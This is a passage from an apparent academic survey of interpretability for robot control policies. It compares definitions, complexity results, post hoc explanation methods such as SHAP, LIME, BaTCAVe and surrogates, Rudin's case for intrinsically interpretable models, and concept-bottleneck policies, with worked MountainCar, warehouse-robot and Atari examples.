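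Researchers still call whole classes of model interpretable despite Lipton's argument. Marton's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, opens with the heading "Everybody loves decision trees for their interpretability" and describes that interpretability as inherent. Its example tree decides credit applications with three tests, on existing loans, account balance and age, and anyone could follow it. Lipton's objection concerns much larger trees, such as one with three hundred tests.

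He doesn't say where the limit lies. He grants that "reasonable" time is subjective, but remarks that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude because human cognition is limited. That is still a wide range for robot policies, since a policy with nine thousand numbers is only three orders of magnitude larger than the MountainCar policy, which has nine.

### Whether the person's prediction matches the output

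Timing someone's arithmetic measures patience as well as understanding. A different approach is to ask whether the person can say what the model will do, by whatever route they like. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, turn this into a mathematical definition. Let m be the model, h the user's own way of predicting, and τ a translation from the model's variables into the user's terms. The model is interpretable to that user if

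τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Barbiero and colleagues compare two results. For the first, someone runs the model and translates its output. For the second, someone translates the input and the user makes a prediction from it. If the two results always match, the model and the user satisfy what Barbiero and colleagues call inference equivariance. They compare the procedure to the Turing test, as does *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* (2025), which stated the idea earlier.

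A user of the MountainCar policy might learn only the rough rule "push the way the car is rolling". At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the user correctly predicts a push to the right. At v = −0.005, the user wrongly predicts a push to the left. Over all combinations of position and velocity, the rough rule gives the correct action about three-quarters of the time. A user who knows the exact switching line but forgets about "no push" is right about nine-tenths of the time, and one who has worked out all the boundaries is always right. Barbiero and colleagues describe interpretability as a spectrum for this sort of reason. However, these fractions count every combination equally, while the car visits some more often than others, so a user who is right nine times in ten could still be wrong in most of the situations that decide whether the car reaches the flag.

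The translation has to preserve the distinctions that the right answer depends on. Here the answer depends on the direction, so no rule can succeed if the only available word is "moving". Whether the user thinks "left" or the German "links" makes no difference.

Barbiero and colleagues accept that, under their definition, every function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable τ and h. A user who had memorised every weight in a robot's neural network, and could do the network's calculations fast enough, would satisfy the equation. So the definition separates readable policies from unreadable ones only after someone decides what kind of user h can be.

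The words "for every input" cause a different problem. Success on a sample of inputs doesn't guarantee success on the rest, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of variables. An image of 10 × 10 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or roughly 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. (Barbiero and colleagues say that this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. It doesn't, and one would need an image of about 17 × 17 pixels for that, but checking them all is hopeless either way.)

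The MountainCar example is an argument against testing a model from the outside, one input at a time. The two inputs are decimal numbers with more combinations than anyone could list, but three straight lines on the graph paper determine the policy's action for all of them. Someone who can read a policy may be able to prove that their predictions are right, without having to keep sampling as an outside observer must.

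### Conditions that make the check manageable

For policies that are harder to read, the proposed remedy is to find a smaller set of variables. If the camera network set the warehouse robot's speed based only on whether anyone is within one metre and whether anyone is within three, the table of cases would have at most four rows, one of them impossible, instead of a row for every possible image. Barbiero and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that the check takes fewer than exponentially many steps exactly when some smaller set of variables keeps everything relevant to the output and has a sound translation into the user's terms.

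The theorem helps less with the perception that feeds the decision. Someone still has to show that the network depends only on those two facts and gets them right, and there are as many possible images as before.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, make such conditions part of the definition itself. A symmetry is a property that survives some change, as a circle looks the same however one turns it. This position paper holds that a user's ability to predict the output is "essential (but not enough)", because somebody can predict a model without understanding how it works inside. It therefore adds three symmetries to inference equivariance:

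- Information invariance: the model's output depends on the input only through a much smaller summary, which loses nothing relevant to the task.
- Concept-closure invariance: the model's variables apply to the same things as the user's words for them, so that "person nearby" in the model picks out the situations in which the user would say so.
- Structural invariance: the model belongs to a family of functions that this user can reason about.

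The example for structural invariance is a function of two binary inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One user, a student, can reason only with weighted sums. No weighted sum can be above a threshold when exactly one input is 1 and below it otherwise, because its values for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the same total as its values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The other user, a researcher, can also use a term that is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Subtracting twice that term from the sum of the inputs gives the function, so it is interpretable to the researcher but not to the student.

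The example shows how much the formal user differs from a real person. Any real student can say "the light is on if exactly one switch is up", whatever equations they know. The paper describes each user by a set of properties, such as linearity or sparsity (reliance on only a few inputs), and those properties are "assumed to be given". Finding out which ones a warehouse technician has would presumably require psychological research.

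The paper also responds to the view, which it takes from Murphy (2023), that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition and never will. It replies that a universal definition can still mention the user, and so give different results for different users. This seems right about the form of the definition, but it doesn't help much with applying it, which requires the missing facts about the user. The paper also acknowledges that symmetries may not capture everything people mean by interpretability, since there is no agreed formal account even of "simple". It calls its claim that four symmetries suffice a hypothesis.

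*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, June 2026) sets three conditions that a model must meet for a "bounded formal user", who has a fixed vocabulary, a way of judging how well each word applies, and limited time or computing power. First, the model's concepts must increase and decrease with the user's own. If the user thinks that one person is nearer than another, the model must rank them the same way. Second, a change that does not affect any shared concept must not affect the output. Third, the model may combine the concepts only in ways the user can handle.

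Researchers could test the condition on outputs with a robot, although the result depends on the vocabulary of concepts that the network shares with the user. Sagar and colleagues' network responded to the brightness of a box. If "obstacle" is the only shared concept, the network breaks the condition, because the box was an obstacle whatever its brightness. If the vocabulary also includes "dark", the condition allows the same behaviour.

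*The Standard Interpretable Model* expresses what a user can handle as a family of functions, which it describes by the operations that leave its members unchanged. For instance, a linear function stays the same if you replace its value at each point with the average of its values at equal distances on either side. The MountainCar scores pass this test. For example, when p = −0.5, the score for pushing left is 0.0905 at v = 0 and −0.5261 at v = 0.02, and their average, −0.2178, is the score at v = 0.01.

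Walker2d's 102 weights also pass, and 102,000 would too. Size matters, according to the paper, and no human could meaningfully process a rule with a thousand conditions. The test could also require the output to ignore most of the inputs, but someone would still have to choose how many it may use, which is the same judgment Lipton's word "reasonable" leaves open. The linearity condition alone also lets the weights depend on features outside the shared vocabulary, through any function a computer can learn. A neural network could pick new weights for the robot at every step, and the policy would still count as linear. The condition on outputs forbids this, so a manufacturer who reported only that a policy was "linear in human concepts" would have left out an important condition.

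*The Standard Interpretable Model* offers a template in which different premises about the user lead to different theories of interpretability, much as different postulates lead to different geometries. This is a sensible way to organise the subject, but it means that two manufacturers can each correctly prove their policy interpretable for users who have little in common.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a policy

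Another line of work assesses interpretability without human users. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of models by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about them. A class is more interpretable if the questions take less computation to answer. MountainCar can illustrate the questions, although the formal results cover only models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

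One question is what minimum change would have altered the decision. At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01 the car pushes right, and it would have pushed left if its velocity had been about 0.019 lower. A second question is which inputs are a sufficient reason for the decision, meaning that they settle it whatever the other inputs are. If the car is rolling left at 0.05, its velocity is a sufficient reason, because the policy then pushes left at every position. At v = 0.01, neither input is sufficient alone. A third question is how many combinations of values for the other inputs lead to a given output when some inputs are fixed. With the position fixed at −0.5, about 54 per cent of the possible velocities lead to a push to the right.

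Barceló and colleagues asked these questions about a generalised form of decision tree, perceptrons (a weighted sum compared with a threshold) and neural networks with more layers. In the table, "polynomial" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other entries name classes of problem that computer scientists strongly suspect cannot all be solved in polynomial time. Σ₂ᵖ is thought to be harder than NP, and #P, a class of counting problems, harder still.

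| Question | Trees (generalised) | Perceptrons | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a proposed sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A program can count completions in an ordinary tree by visiting each endpoint, working out how many inputs lead there and adding up the totals. It can find the smallest sufficient reason in a perceptron by taking the inputs in order of influence until the remaining ones can no longer change the output. Neither shortcut works if the two tasks are swapped, and for a neural network there is generally no such shortcut for any of these tasks.

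Every question is easier to answer for trees than for neural networks, and every question except counting is easier for perceptrons than for neural networks. As intended, these results agree with what most people in the field already believed. Barceló and colleagues also use a finer measure of difficulty to show that some questions are harder for deep networks than for shallow ones. Neither trees nor linear models are better on every question, so which is more interpretable depends on the question being asked.

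The entry for the smallest sufficient reason in a tree shows that a readable model can still be hard to explain concisely. A person can follow the path to any one decision, but the path may include tests that don't affect the outcome, and in a large tree the shortest sufficient reason can be very hard to find. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies this problem for trees and lists of rules whose workings are fully accessible. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) uses the same method to define a class of models as more locally interpretable if explaining one decision is strictly easier than giving the corresponding explanation of the whole model. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that when explanations only have to hold with some probability, the difficulty can vary a great deal with the distribution of inputs. For a robot, that distribution depends on where the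 policy takes it.

The approach is limited as a test of one particular policy because it describes how the worst cases grow across a whole class. It gives the same rating to a linear model with nine numbers and one with nine thousand, though Lipton argued that a person would rate them differently. Barceló and colleagues don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and they acknowledge that most definitions refer to people in a way that theirs does not.

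Still, few engineers will ever inspect a robot with only a pencil. An engineer who has Walker2d's 102 weights in a spreadsheet can reproduce any motor command at once, and can have a program search for the smallest change in the inputs that would have reversed a motor. In practice, that engineer cares how fast a computer can answer, not that the arithmetic takes 34 minutes by hand. A technician beside a fallen robot with only a printout would probably do better with the tree.

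## Post hoc explanation and intrinsically interpretable policies

When a neural network controls a robot, engineers usually leave the network as it is and use a separate procedure to explain its behavior. This is called post hoc explanation. The alternative is an intrinsically interpretable policy, which a person can read in the form in which it runs. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) observe that post hoc methods are attractive because they work on almost any model, but that the way they work can also make their explanations unfaithful to the model.

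### Dividing an action among its inputs

Suppose a network controls the warehouse robot's speed and has just chosen 0.2 metres per second, with a person nearby and a heavy load on board. An engineer can't read the network but can run it on altered inputs, and gets these speeds:

| | No heavy load | Heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody nearby | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Person nearby | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Feature attribution methods divide the drop in speed from 1.2 to 0.2 between the two inputs. How to divide it is not obvious, because a heavy load lowers the speed by 0.4 in an empty aisle but by only 0.1 when someone is near.

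SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, borrows a formula that game theorists use to share a payout among players. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. In the simplest version, v(S) is the network's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have baseline values (here, nobody nearby and no heavy load). In other words, add the features one at a time in every possible order, and average the change that feature i makes when its turn comes.

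Two features can be added in two orders. The person changes the speed by −0.9 if added first and by −0.6 if added after the load, which averages to −0.75. The load changes it by −0.4 if added first and by −0.1 if added after the person, which averages to −0.25. The two averages add up to −1.0, the total drop to be explained. With 20 features, there are about a million combinations to run, so software usually estimates the values from a sample.

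LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) also switches features on and off, but then fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to cases that resemble the actual one. If the weight halves with each feature switched off, the model gives −0.70 for the person and −0.20 for the load. If the engineer leaves out the case with both features off, it gives −0.60 and −0.10. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare such weighting schemes in *Explaining Explanations in AI* and conclude that nobody can say in advance which is better. Here, all of them show that the person mattered more. But the robot would have gone 0.1 faster without its load, so SHAP's 0.25 would mislead a supervisor who wanted to know that difference.

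The baseline must also be chosen, which is difficult for camera images because pixels can only be replaced, not removed. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that comparing an image with a uniform grey makes grey pixels look irrelevant, while comparing it with a blurred copy makes the model seem insensitive to colour. Blurring a dark box leaves it dark, so a map made with a blurred baseline could easily have missed what Sagar and colleagues' small robot was responding to.

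Some methods need no baseline because they measure how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. These methods can fail on a policy with thresholds. The speed tree described earlier sets the speed to 0.3 metres per second whenever the nearest person is between one and three metres away. At two metres, a tiny change in distance doesn't affect the speed, so such a method would give distance an importance of zero, even though it is the tree's only input.

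Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows an image whose heat map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its heat map for "transverse flute". A heat map of the robot's camera image might similarly highlight the same pair of legs as evidence for stopping and for driving on.

### Testing for a concept

The method that showed Sagar and colleagues' robot was reacting to darkness is BaTCAVe (Bayesian Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). It starts from a concept that a person has named rather than from pixels. The user collects inputs that show the concept, such as dark images, and a contrasting set, such as light ones. The software runs both sets through the network, records the values at one layer, and looks for a direction in the space of those values that separates the two sets. For each test input, it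 then calculates whether a small step in that direction would move the output further towards the behaviour of interest, such as avoiding an obstacle. The score is the share of test inputs for which it would.

Several directions may separate the examples about equally well, so BaTCAVe draws R of them from a probability distribution and averages the results over N test inputs:

score = (1 / RN) × Σ Σ 1[ gradient at the input · direction > 0 ]

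The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The score's uncertainty is its spread across directions. Sagar and colleagues advise engineers to disregard the score if no direction separates the two sets accurately. If the separation is accurate but the uncertainty is high, they say several explanations are possible, most likely because the test inputs lack variety. If the separation is accurate and the uncertainty is low, they consider the explanation highly trustworthy. They leave the thresholds to the user, but suggest stricter ones for approving a self-driving car than for debugging an arm on an assembly line.

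Sagar and colleagues also tested a simulated arm that had learned from demonstrations to lift a cube. For upward movements, information about the object scored 0.98 ± 0.10 and the position of the arm's end scored 0.99 ± 0.04. The gripper's opening scored 0.39 ± 0.48. That spread is close to the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1 with that average, so an engineer can learn almost nothing from it. They report that object information scored high with low uncertainty, which holds for most of the movements they list but less so for sideways movement in a task with a nut, where it scored 0.64 ± 0.47. When they gave a policy a camera and a written instruction in place of the position sensors, the scores for image concepts were highly uncertain.

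The method helped the researchers debug the small wheeled robot. When they retrained only the network's last layer, orange became more prominent relative to darkness, as they had intended.

One weakness is that the score counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept with a negligible positive effect on every input would score a perfect 1. The researchers' follow-up test with the brightness of the box is therefore important. Sagar and colleagues also acknowledge that the quality of the explanations depends on which concepts the user tests. BaTCAVe could not have identified darkness if nobody had chosen to test for it.

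### Counterfactuals and selected runs

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have led to a different output. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a method by Wachter and colleagues that searches for an altered input c by solving

min over c, max over λ: λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, x)

where x is the actual input, f the model, T the output that the user asks about, and d a measure of distance. Raising λ forces the output towards T, while the second term keeps c close to x. If the supervisor asks what it would have taken for the robot to drive at 0.8 metres per second, the table of speeds gives the answer: nobody nearby, with the same load.

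Unlike an attribution, this counterfactual statement involves no approximation, and anyone who can run the network can check it. But the method returns a single alternative, which may not be the one the person cares about. Someone also has to define the distance d, which means deciding whether moving a person two metres is a bigger change than unloading 20 kilograms. With images, the nearest alternative may differ only by scattered pixel changes too faint to see. For policies, a counterfactual about one step may also describe a situation that the policy would never have reached. For example, a car can't have a different velocity at the same spot without having driven differently beforehand.

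People can also learn about a policy by watching it, if someone picks informative runs. Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, select runs with an evolutionary algorithm. It starts the policy from many initial states, keeps the starts that lead to the most informative runs, and recombines and mutates them to get new ones. Three quantities determine how informative a run is:

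- local diversity, the fraction of all positions that the run visits
- certainty, the average probability that the policy assigned to the actions it took
- global diversity, the distance from the most similar run already in the set, scaled to the size of the space

A run's fitness is its global diversity plus its distance from the nearest other run, measured with local diversity and certainty as coordinates. Suppose the set contains one run that covers 12 per cent of the floor with a certainty of 0.95. The distance from it to a new run that covers 30 per cent with a certainty of 0.55 is √(0.18² + 0.40²), or about 0.44, while the distance to a near copy is almost zero.

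Altmann and colleagues' formula gives higher scores to runs that differ from the others, so an unusually confident run can score as well as a hesitant one, even though they say low certainty is revealing because it shows where a policy hesitates. They report clearly better demonstrations than random selection in grid worlds, which are simple simulated mazes. In continuous control, the approach worked best for policies early in training. These comparisons rest on computed scores, so they don't establish that people who watched the runs understood the policy any better. Even a good selection of runs shows only what a robot does, so a viewer might notice that it hesitates at one junction without learning why.

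### Surrogates and what fidelity leaves out

A surrogate covers more of a network's behavior because it is a complete policy fitted to imitate the network. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare surrogates to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large or very small scales. Physicists know roughly where those limits are, but explainable AI, they complain, generally avoids testing where its approximations hold. They also warn that a surrogate can mislead anyone who doesn't know its limits.

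The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity. If π is the network, g the surrogate and s₁ to s_N a sample of states, then for a policy that chooses among distinct actions

fidelity = (1/N) × Σ 1[ g(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ) ].

For continuous actions, researchers often use the mean squared error instead, (1/N) × Σ (g(sᵢ) − π(sᵢ))², where lower is better.

A surrogate's fidelity, the share of decisions on which it agrees with the network, means little without a description of the states on which it was measured. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and runs for 100 seconds. A person crosses its path once, and the network commands it to stop for five seconds and to drive the rest of the time. A surrogate with the single rule "always drive" agrees with the network on 950 of the 1,000 decisions, a fidelity of 95 per cent, but it omits the stop, which is the behaviour people would most want explained.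 If half the sampled decisions came from moments when someone was in the way, the same surrogate would score 50 per cent.

A surrogate could agree perfectly with the network and still use different information. Rudin illustrates this with COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. Similarly, the rule "avoid anything orange" would presumably have matched Sagar and colleagues' network on every photograph of their box, although the network was responding to darkness.

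*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for building surrogates for continuous actions. The software runs the network, collects the states it visits, adds some random variation and records the network's action in each state. It divides the states into regions using a tree whose tests compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold, and fits a linear formula for each action in each region. It then merges similar regions and drops terms that make little difference. For a version of MountainCar with continuous acceleration, the result is two rules. One sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the position and v the velocity, and three conditions determine which rule applies. The two rules perform as well as the original network.

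Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with ordinary decision trees and two other rule learners on nine simulated control tasks, the largest with 17 inputs and six outputs. They averaged each result over nine training runs and measured each model's performance over 1,000 episodes. ORCAID's surrogates generally kept most of the network's reward and were consistently smaller than those of the closest competitor, Cubist. Cubist did slightly better on the largest task, but the difference was not statistically significant. A lower error did not always mean a higher reward, because small deviations can build up, as in behaviour cloning.

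Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models rate the surrogates' interpretability from 1 to 5 on 15 questions, without seeing how well each surrogate performed. The models rated ORCAID higher than ordinary trees on seven of the nine tasks (4.3 against 2.1 on MountainCar) and lower on the other two. The researchers acknowledge that they have yet to show that these ratings agree with human judgement, and they leave a human survey to future work. Until then, the ratings are weak evidence that people find ORCAID's rules easier to follow. The parameter counts are more reliable, but they measure size rather than how easily people can follow the rules.

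### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. Most of the examples come from courts and hospitals, so it is worth checking whether each premise holds for robots.

One premise is that models can be interpretable without losing accuracy, which Rudin claims mainly for structured data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, and researchers gained far more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A robot's joint angles and measured distances are structured data of this kind, but camera images aren't. For images,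 Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy.

Rudin also argues that explanations of opaque models cannot be completely faithful, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation is wrong 10 per cent of the time and people can't tell when, Rudin says, they can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This is a good argument against surrogates, but it doesn't apply to every post hoc explanation. For example, "The robot would have driven on if nobody had been nearby" may be exactly true without being a model of the whole network. Rudin objects to counterfactuals on other grounds, including that the smallest change may differ from person to person.

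Rudin also argues that opaque models are hard to combine with outside information. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and judges are supposed to allow for it somehow, though many may not know that it is missing. A warehouse supervisor has a similar problem when the floor is wet. The supervisor can raise the stopping distance in the speed tree from one metre to one and a half, but the network has no corresponding number to change.

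The last premise concerns complexity. If clerks get 1 per cent of COMPAS entries wrong, most completed forms will contain at least one error. People rarely type in a robot's inputs by hand, but complexity creates a related problem in robotics, because engineers with an opaque policy and an explanation of it have two models to debug.

Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that some applications might need an opaque model, although Rudin had not encountered a high-stakes application that did. The article considers two possible rules. The stricter rule would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A provision of the EU AI Act quoted by Lopez-Miguel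 and colleagues instead requires the instructions for a high-risk system to cover its capabilities "to provide information relevant to explain its output". A manufacturer could presumably satisfy this requirement with a post hoc explanation.

### Replies to Rudin

Lipton replies that an explanation can be informative without revealing how a model works. For example, a diagnostic model can help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases. The opaque model also keeps its full performance, and Lipton warns against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy an institutional bias against new methods. But Lipton also cites work that supports Rudin, in which Krening and colleagues used one model to choose an agent's actions and trained another to produce the explanations that human players had given. Such explanations may sound plausible without describing the agent's decisions faithfully.

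Another reply is that for some tasks no readable model performs well enough. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* states that many real problems are beyond intrinsically explainable algorithms, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, opaque or not. For robots, this argument would justify an opaque policy that injures fewer people than the best readable one. But it is hard to show that no good readable policy exists, since failure to find one may only mean that nobody tried very hard. Rudin's weaker rule would help because it would oblige manufacturers to look for one and publish the result.

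Mittelstadt and colleagues share Rudin's worry about approximations but reach a different conclusion. They use research in philosophy and psychology to argue that everyday explanations are contrastive, selective and social. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, expect one or two relevant causes, and ask again if the answer doesn't help. A picker who asks "why did it stop instead of going round me?" wants an answer to that question, not a copy of the policy. Mittelstadt and colleagues therefore want explanations that people can question and use to contest a decision. They also warn that whoever chooses the explanation can choose one that discourages complaints. A manufacturer could truthfully tell an injured worker that the robot would have stopped if the worker had stood half a metre to the left, without mentioning that its stopping distance was too short.

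A readable policy does not automatically answer the picker's question either. *No silver bullet*, an article on interpretable models in high-risk settings, argues that people cannot in general find correct explanations free of redundancy by inspecting such models. Suppose a decision tree first tests whether the load is heavy and then, on both branches, stops the robot if anyone is within a metre. The path to "stop" includes the load test, even though the load made no difference. The article proposes computing the explanation instead, which it says is very efficient for decision trees. This is compatible with Barceló and colleagues' result that the smallest sufficient reason in a tree can be hard to find. A program can try dropping each condition in turn and quickly reach a reason from which no more conditions can be removed, but a different, shorter reason may exist.

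A readable policy may still need an explanation, but the explanation can come from the rule that controls the robot, and anyone can check it against that rule.

### When the explanation drives the robot

Engineers can train a network to control a robot and then distil it into a small decision tree. If the network continues to control the robot, the tree is a post hoc explanation and may be wrong about the next action. The same tree is an intrinsically interpretable policy if it replaces the network, because anyone who follows its tests correctly will arrive at the command that the robot receives.

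Surveys disagree on how to classify trees distilled from neural networks. Glanois and colleagues distinguish a readable model from an outside account of a black box, so their classification depends on what the tree is for. Milani and colleagues use the categories intrinsic and post hoc. A distilled tree that controls the robot fits neither very well, because it came from another model but no longer serves to explain it. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, who use this scheme, classify VIPER, a method for distilling networks into trees, as post hoc. Saulières includes surrogates among interpretable policies, and so would count the tree as interpretable whether or not it controls the robot.

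Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe their rules as explanations of opaque policies and contrast them with inherently interpretable ones. At the end of the paper, they suggest that such rules could replace the network. The rules can be either a post hoc explanation, if the network controls the robot, or an interpretable policy, if the rules control it instead.

Saulières's approach is convenient for cataloguing methods, since the same software may produce both kinds of tree. But it is too broad for describing a deployed robot, since a manufacturer could call the robot interpretable because of a tree that has no influence on the motors. Classifying by use, as Glanois and colleagues' definitions imply, avoids this. A buyer told that a robot has an interpretable policy should ask which program computes the motor commands. If the manufacturer says that the tree does, and that it always gives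 the same action for the same input, the buyer can run the tree on the observations in the robot's log and compare its output with the logged commands. Any mismatch shows that something else was involved, such as a network that takes over in difficult situations.

The evidence a manufacturer needs also depends on whether the network or the tree controls the robot. If the network does, the tree's fidelity matters a great deal, particularly in dangerous situations, and the manufacturer has to measure it again whenever the network changes. If the tree does, it can differ from the network without misdescribing the robot, and some differences may even be improvements. The manufacturer then needs evidence of how well the tree itself performs, which safety tests of the original network don't provide. The tree may also have copied the network's faults. A tree distilled from Sagar and colleagues'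 network might well avoid dark objects too, though an engineer would be more likely to notice if one of the tree's branching tests referred to brightness.

The difference would matter after an accident like Temel's imagined collision with a stopped warehouse robot. If a network controlled the robot, the path through the tree is a hypothesis about why it stopped, and investigators would have to test that hypothesis by running the network. If the tree controlled the robot, the path shows which tests produced the stop. If one of those tests was "person within one metre" and nobody was there, investigators would then have to find out where that distance came from.

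## Whether the policy's inputs mean anything to a person

Someone can follow every test in a decision tree and still not know what the robot is reacting to, if the inputs mean nothing to them. In the video game Atari Skiing, a skier has to pass between pairs of flags. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show a tree for this game that steers right in one position because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left flag is more than 15 pixels, which means the gate is off to the right.

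A tree could also read the screen directly. It might steer right if the pixel in row 87, column 62 is darker than 0.4 and the pixel in row 91, column 70 is lighter than 0.7. Anyone can run this tree by hand, so it is simulatable, but it isn't decomposable because its inputs have no meaning of their own. The pixel in row 87 shows snow in one frame and a flag in the next, and no one can tell what it shows just from knowing that it is dark.

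Rules are also hard to express in terms of pixels. If the skier and the flag can each be in any of 100 columns, the test "the flag is more than 15 pixels to the right" covers 3,570 of the 10,000 pairs of positions. A tree that looks at one pixel at a time needs many branches to cover those pairs. Giving the tree the two positions as numbers helps only partly, since each test still compares one position with a fixed threshold. When Delfosse and colleagues withheld distances and other relations between objects, their tree policies did worse in six of nine Atari games. Neural networks did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can compute the relations internally. Readable inputs therefore have to include the quantities a person would use to state the rule.

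### A wrong cue in Pong

Named inputs helped Delfosse and colleagues find a previously unreported fault in policies for Pong, a game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. Their software lists the objects on the screen, computes relations such as distance and speed, and passes these to a decision tree. The branch they inspected compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's code makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a small delay, and over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 0.996. A policy that lines up its paddle with the opponent's therefore nearly always lines it up with the ball.

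This was not apparent from the score. The tree averaged 17.2 points, against 16.4 for a neural network trained on screen images and 14.6 for the human reference. Heat maps for the networks highlighted both paddles and the ball, which looked like sensible play. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it in the game, both the trees and the networks fell to the level of random play.

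The researchers easily repaired the tree by removing the opponent from its inputs and training it again. The new policy scored 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play against an invisible opponent. To make the same change to a pixel-based network, an engineer would have to paint the opponent's paddle out of every image.

Object-based inputs exposed the fault but didn't prevent it. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) makes this point about Pong and proposes COMET, a tool that extracts a causal model of the game so that a policy can depend on the ball rather than on whatever happens to move with it. Finding the fault also took people who knew how Pong should be played, since a newcomer might think "stay level with the other paddle" was good advice.

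Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for similar shortcuts across many Atari games. They changed the games in ways that should mostly make them easier, such as stopping all the cars in a road-crossing game, and tested trained policies without further training. About 130 people practised one game each and then played a changed version, and their scores rose in 13 of 15 games. Pixel-based networks mostly did much worse on the changed games, and even the most robust type lost more than half its performance in ten of the 15. Delfosse and colleagues' object-based trees lost the least, about 20 per cent overall. Colour changes hardly affected the object-based policies, but most gameplay changes did. Shortcuts like the one in Pong therefore seem to be common, and using named objects as inputs reduces the resulting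 losses but doesn't eliminate them.

Delfosse and colleagues gave these trees almost exact object positions, read from the game's memory, an advantage robots lack. They also simulated a worse detector, which missed 5 per cent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels, and policies trained with it did about as well in all but one game. But those policies were neural networks, so the result doesn't show that the trees would do as well with such a detector.

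### From image to action through named concepts

A robot usually has to find the objects in a camera image. In a concept bottleneck, one model turns the raw input into a short list of concepts (variables with meanings people share), and another model, which sees only that list, makes the decision:

image → concept predictor → concept vector → decision rule → action

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptTree*, built such a policy for a robot arm that does kitchen jobs. A fixed camera supplies the image. ResNet-18, an existing image-recognition network whose weights they left unchanged, converts it into 512 numbers. For concept k, the predictor takes a weighted sum zₖ of these numbers and squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

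cₖ = σ(pₖzₖ + qₖ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Training sets pₖ, qₖ and the weights in the sum. The values for all the concepts form the concept vector. For a task that involves heating bread, this vector has 11 entries, including ones for "microwave door open" and "bread inside microwave".

To train the predictor, the researchers need a label yₖ for each concept in each image, 1 if the concept holds and 0 if not. The concept loss, summed over concepts and images, is

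L_concept = −Σ [ yₖ ln cₖ + (1 − yₖ) ln(1 − cₖ) ].

If the bread is in the microwave, a predicted value of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the loss, and a value of 0.555 adds 0.59. A skill loss encourages the predictor to keep whatever the decision needs. For this, a simple linear classifier guesses the expert's choice of skill from the concept vector, and the loss is

L_skill = −Σ ln(probability given to the expert's skill).

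The optimiser minimises L_concept + λL_skill, where λ sets how much the skill counts.

A decision tree, which has no loss of this form, then replaces the linear classifier. With the predictor fixed, a standard algorithm builds the tree one branch at a time, choosing the concept and threshold that best sort the training examples by skill. The tree outputs a skill such as "close microwave", and a separate learned controller moves the arm.

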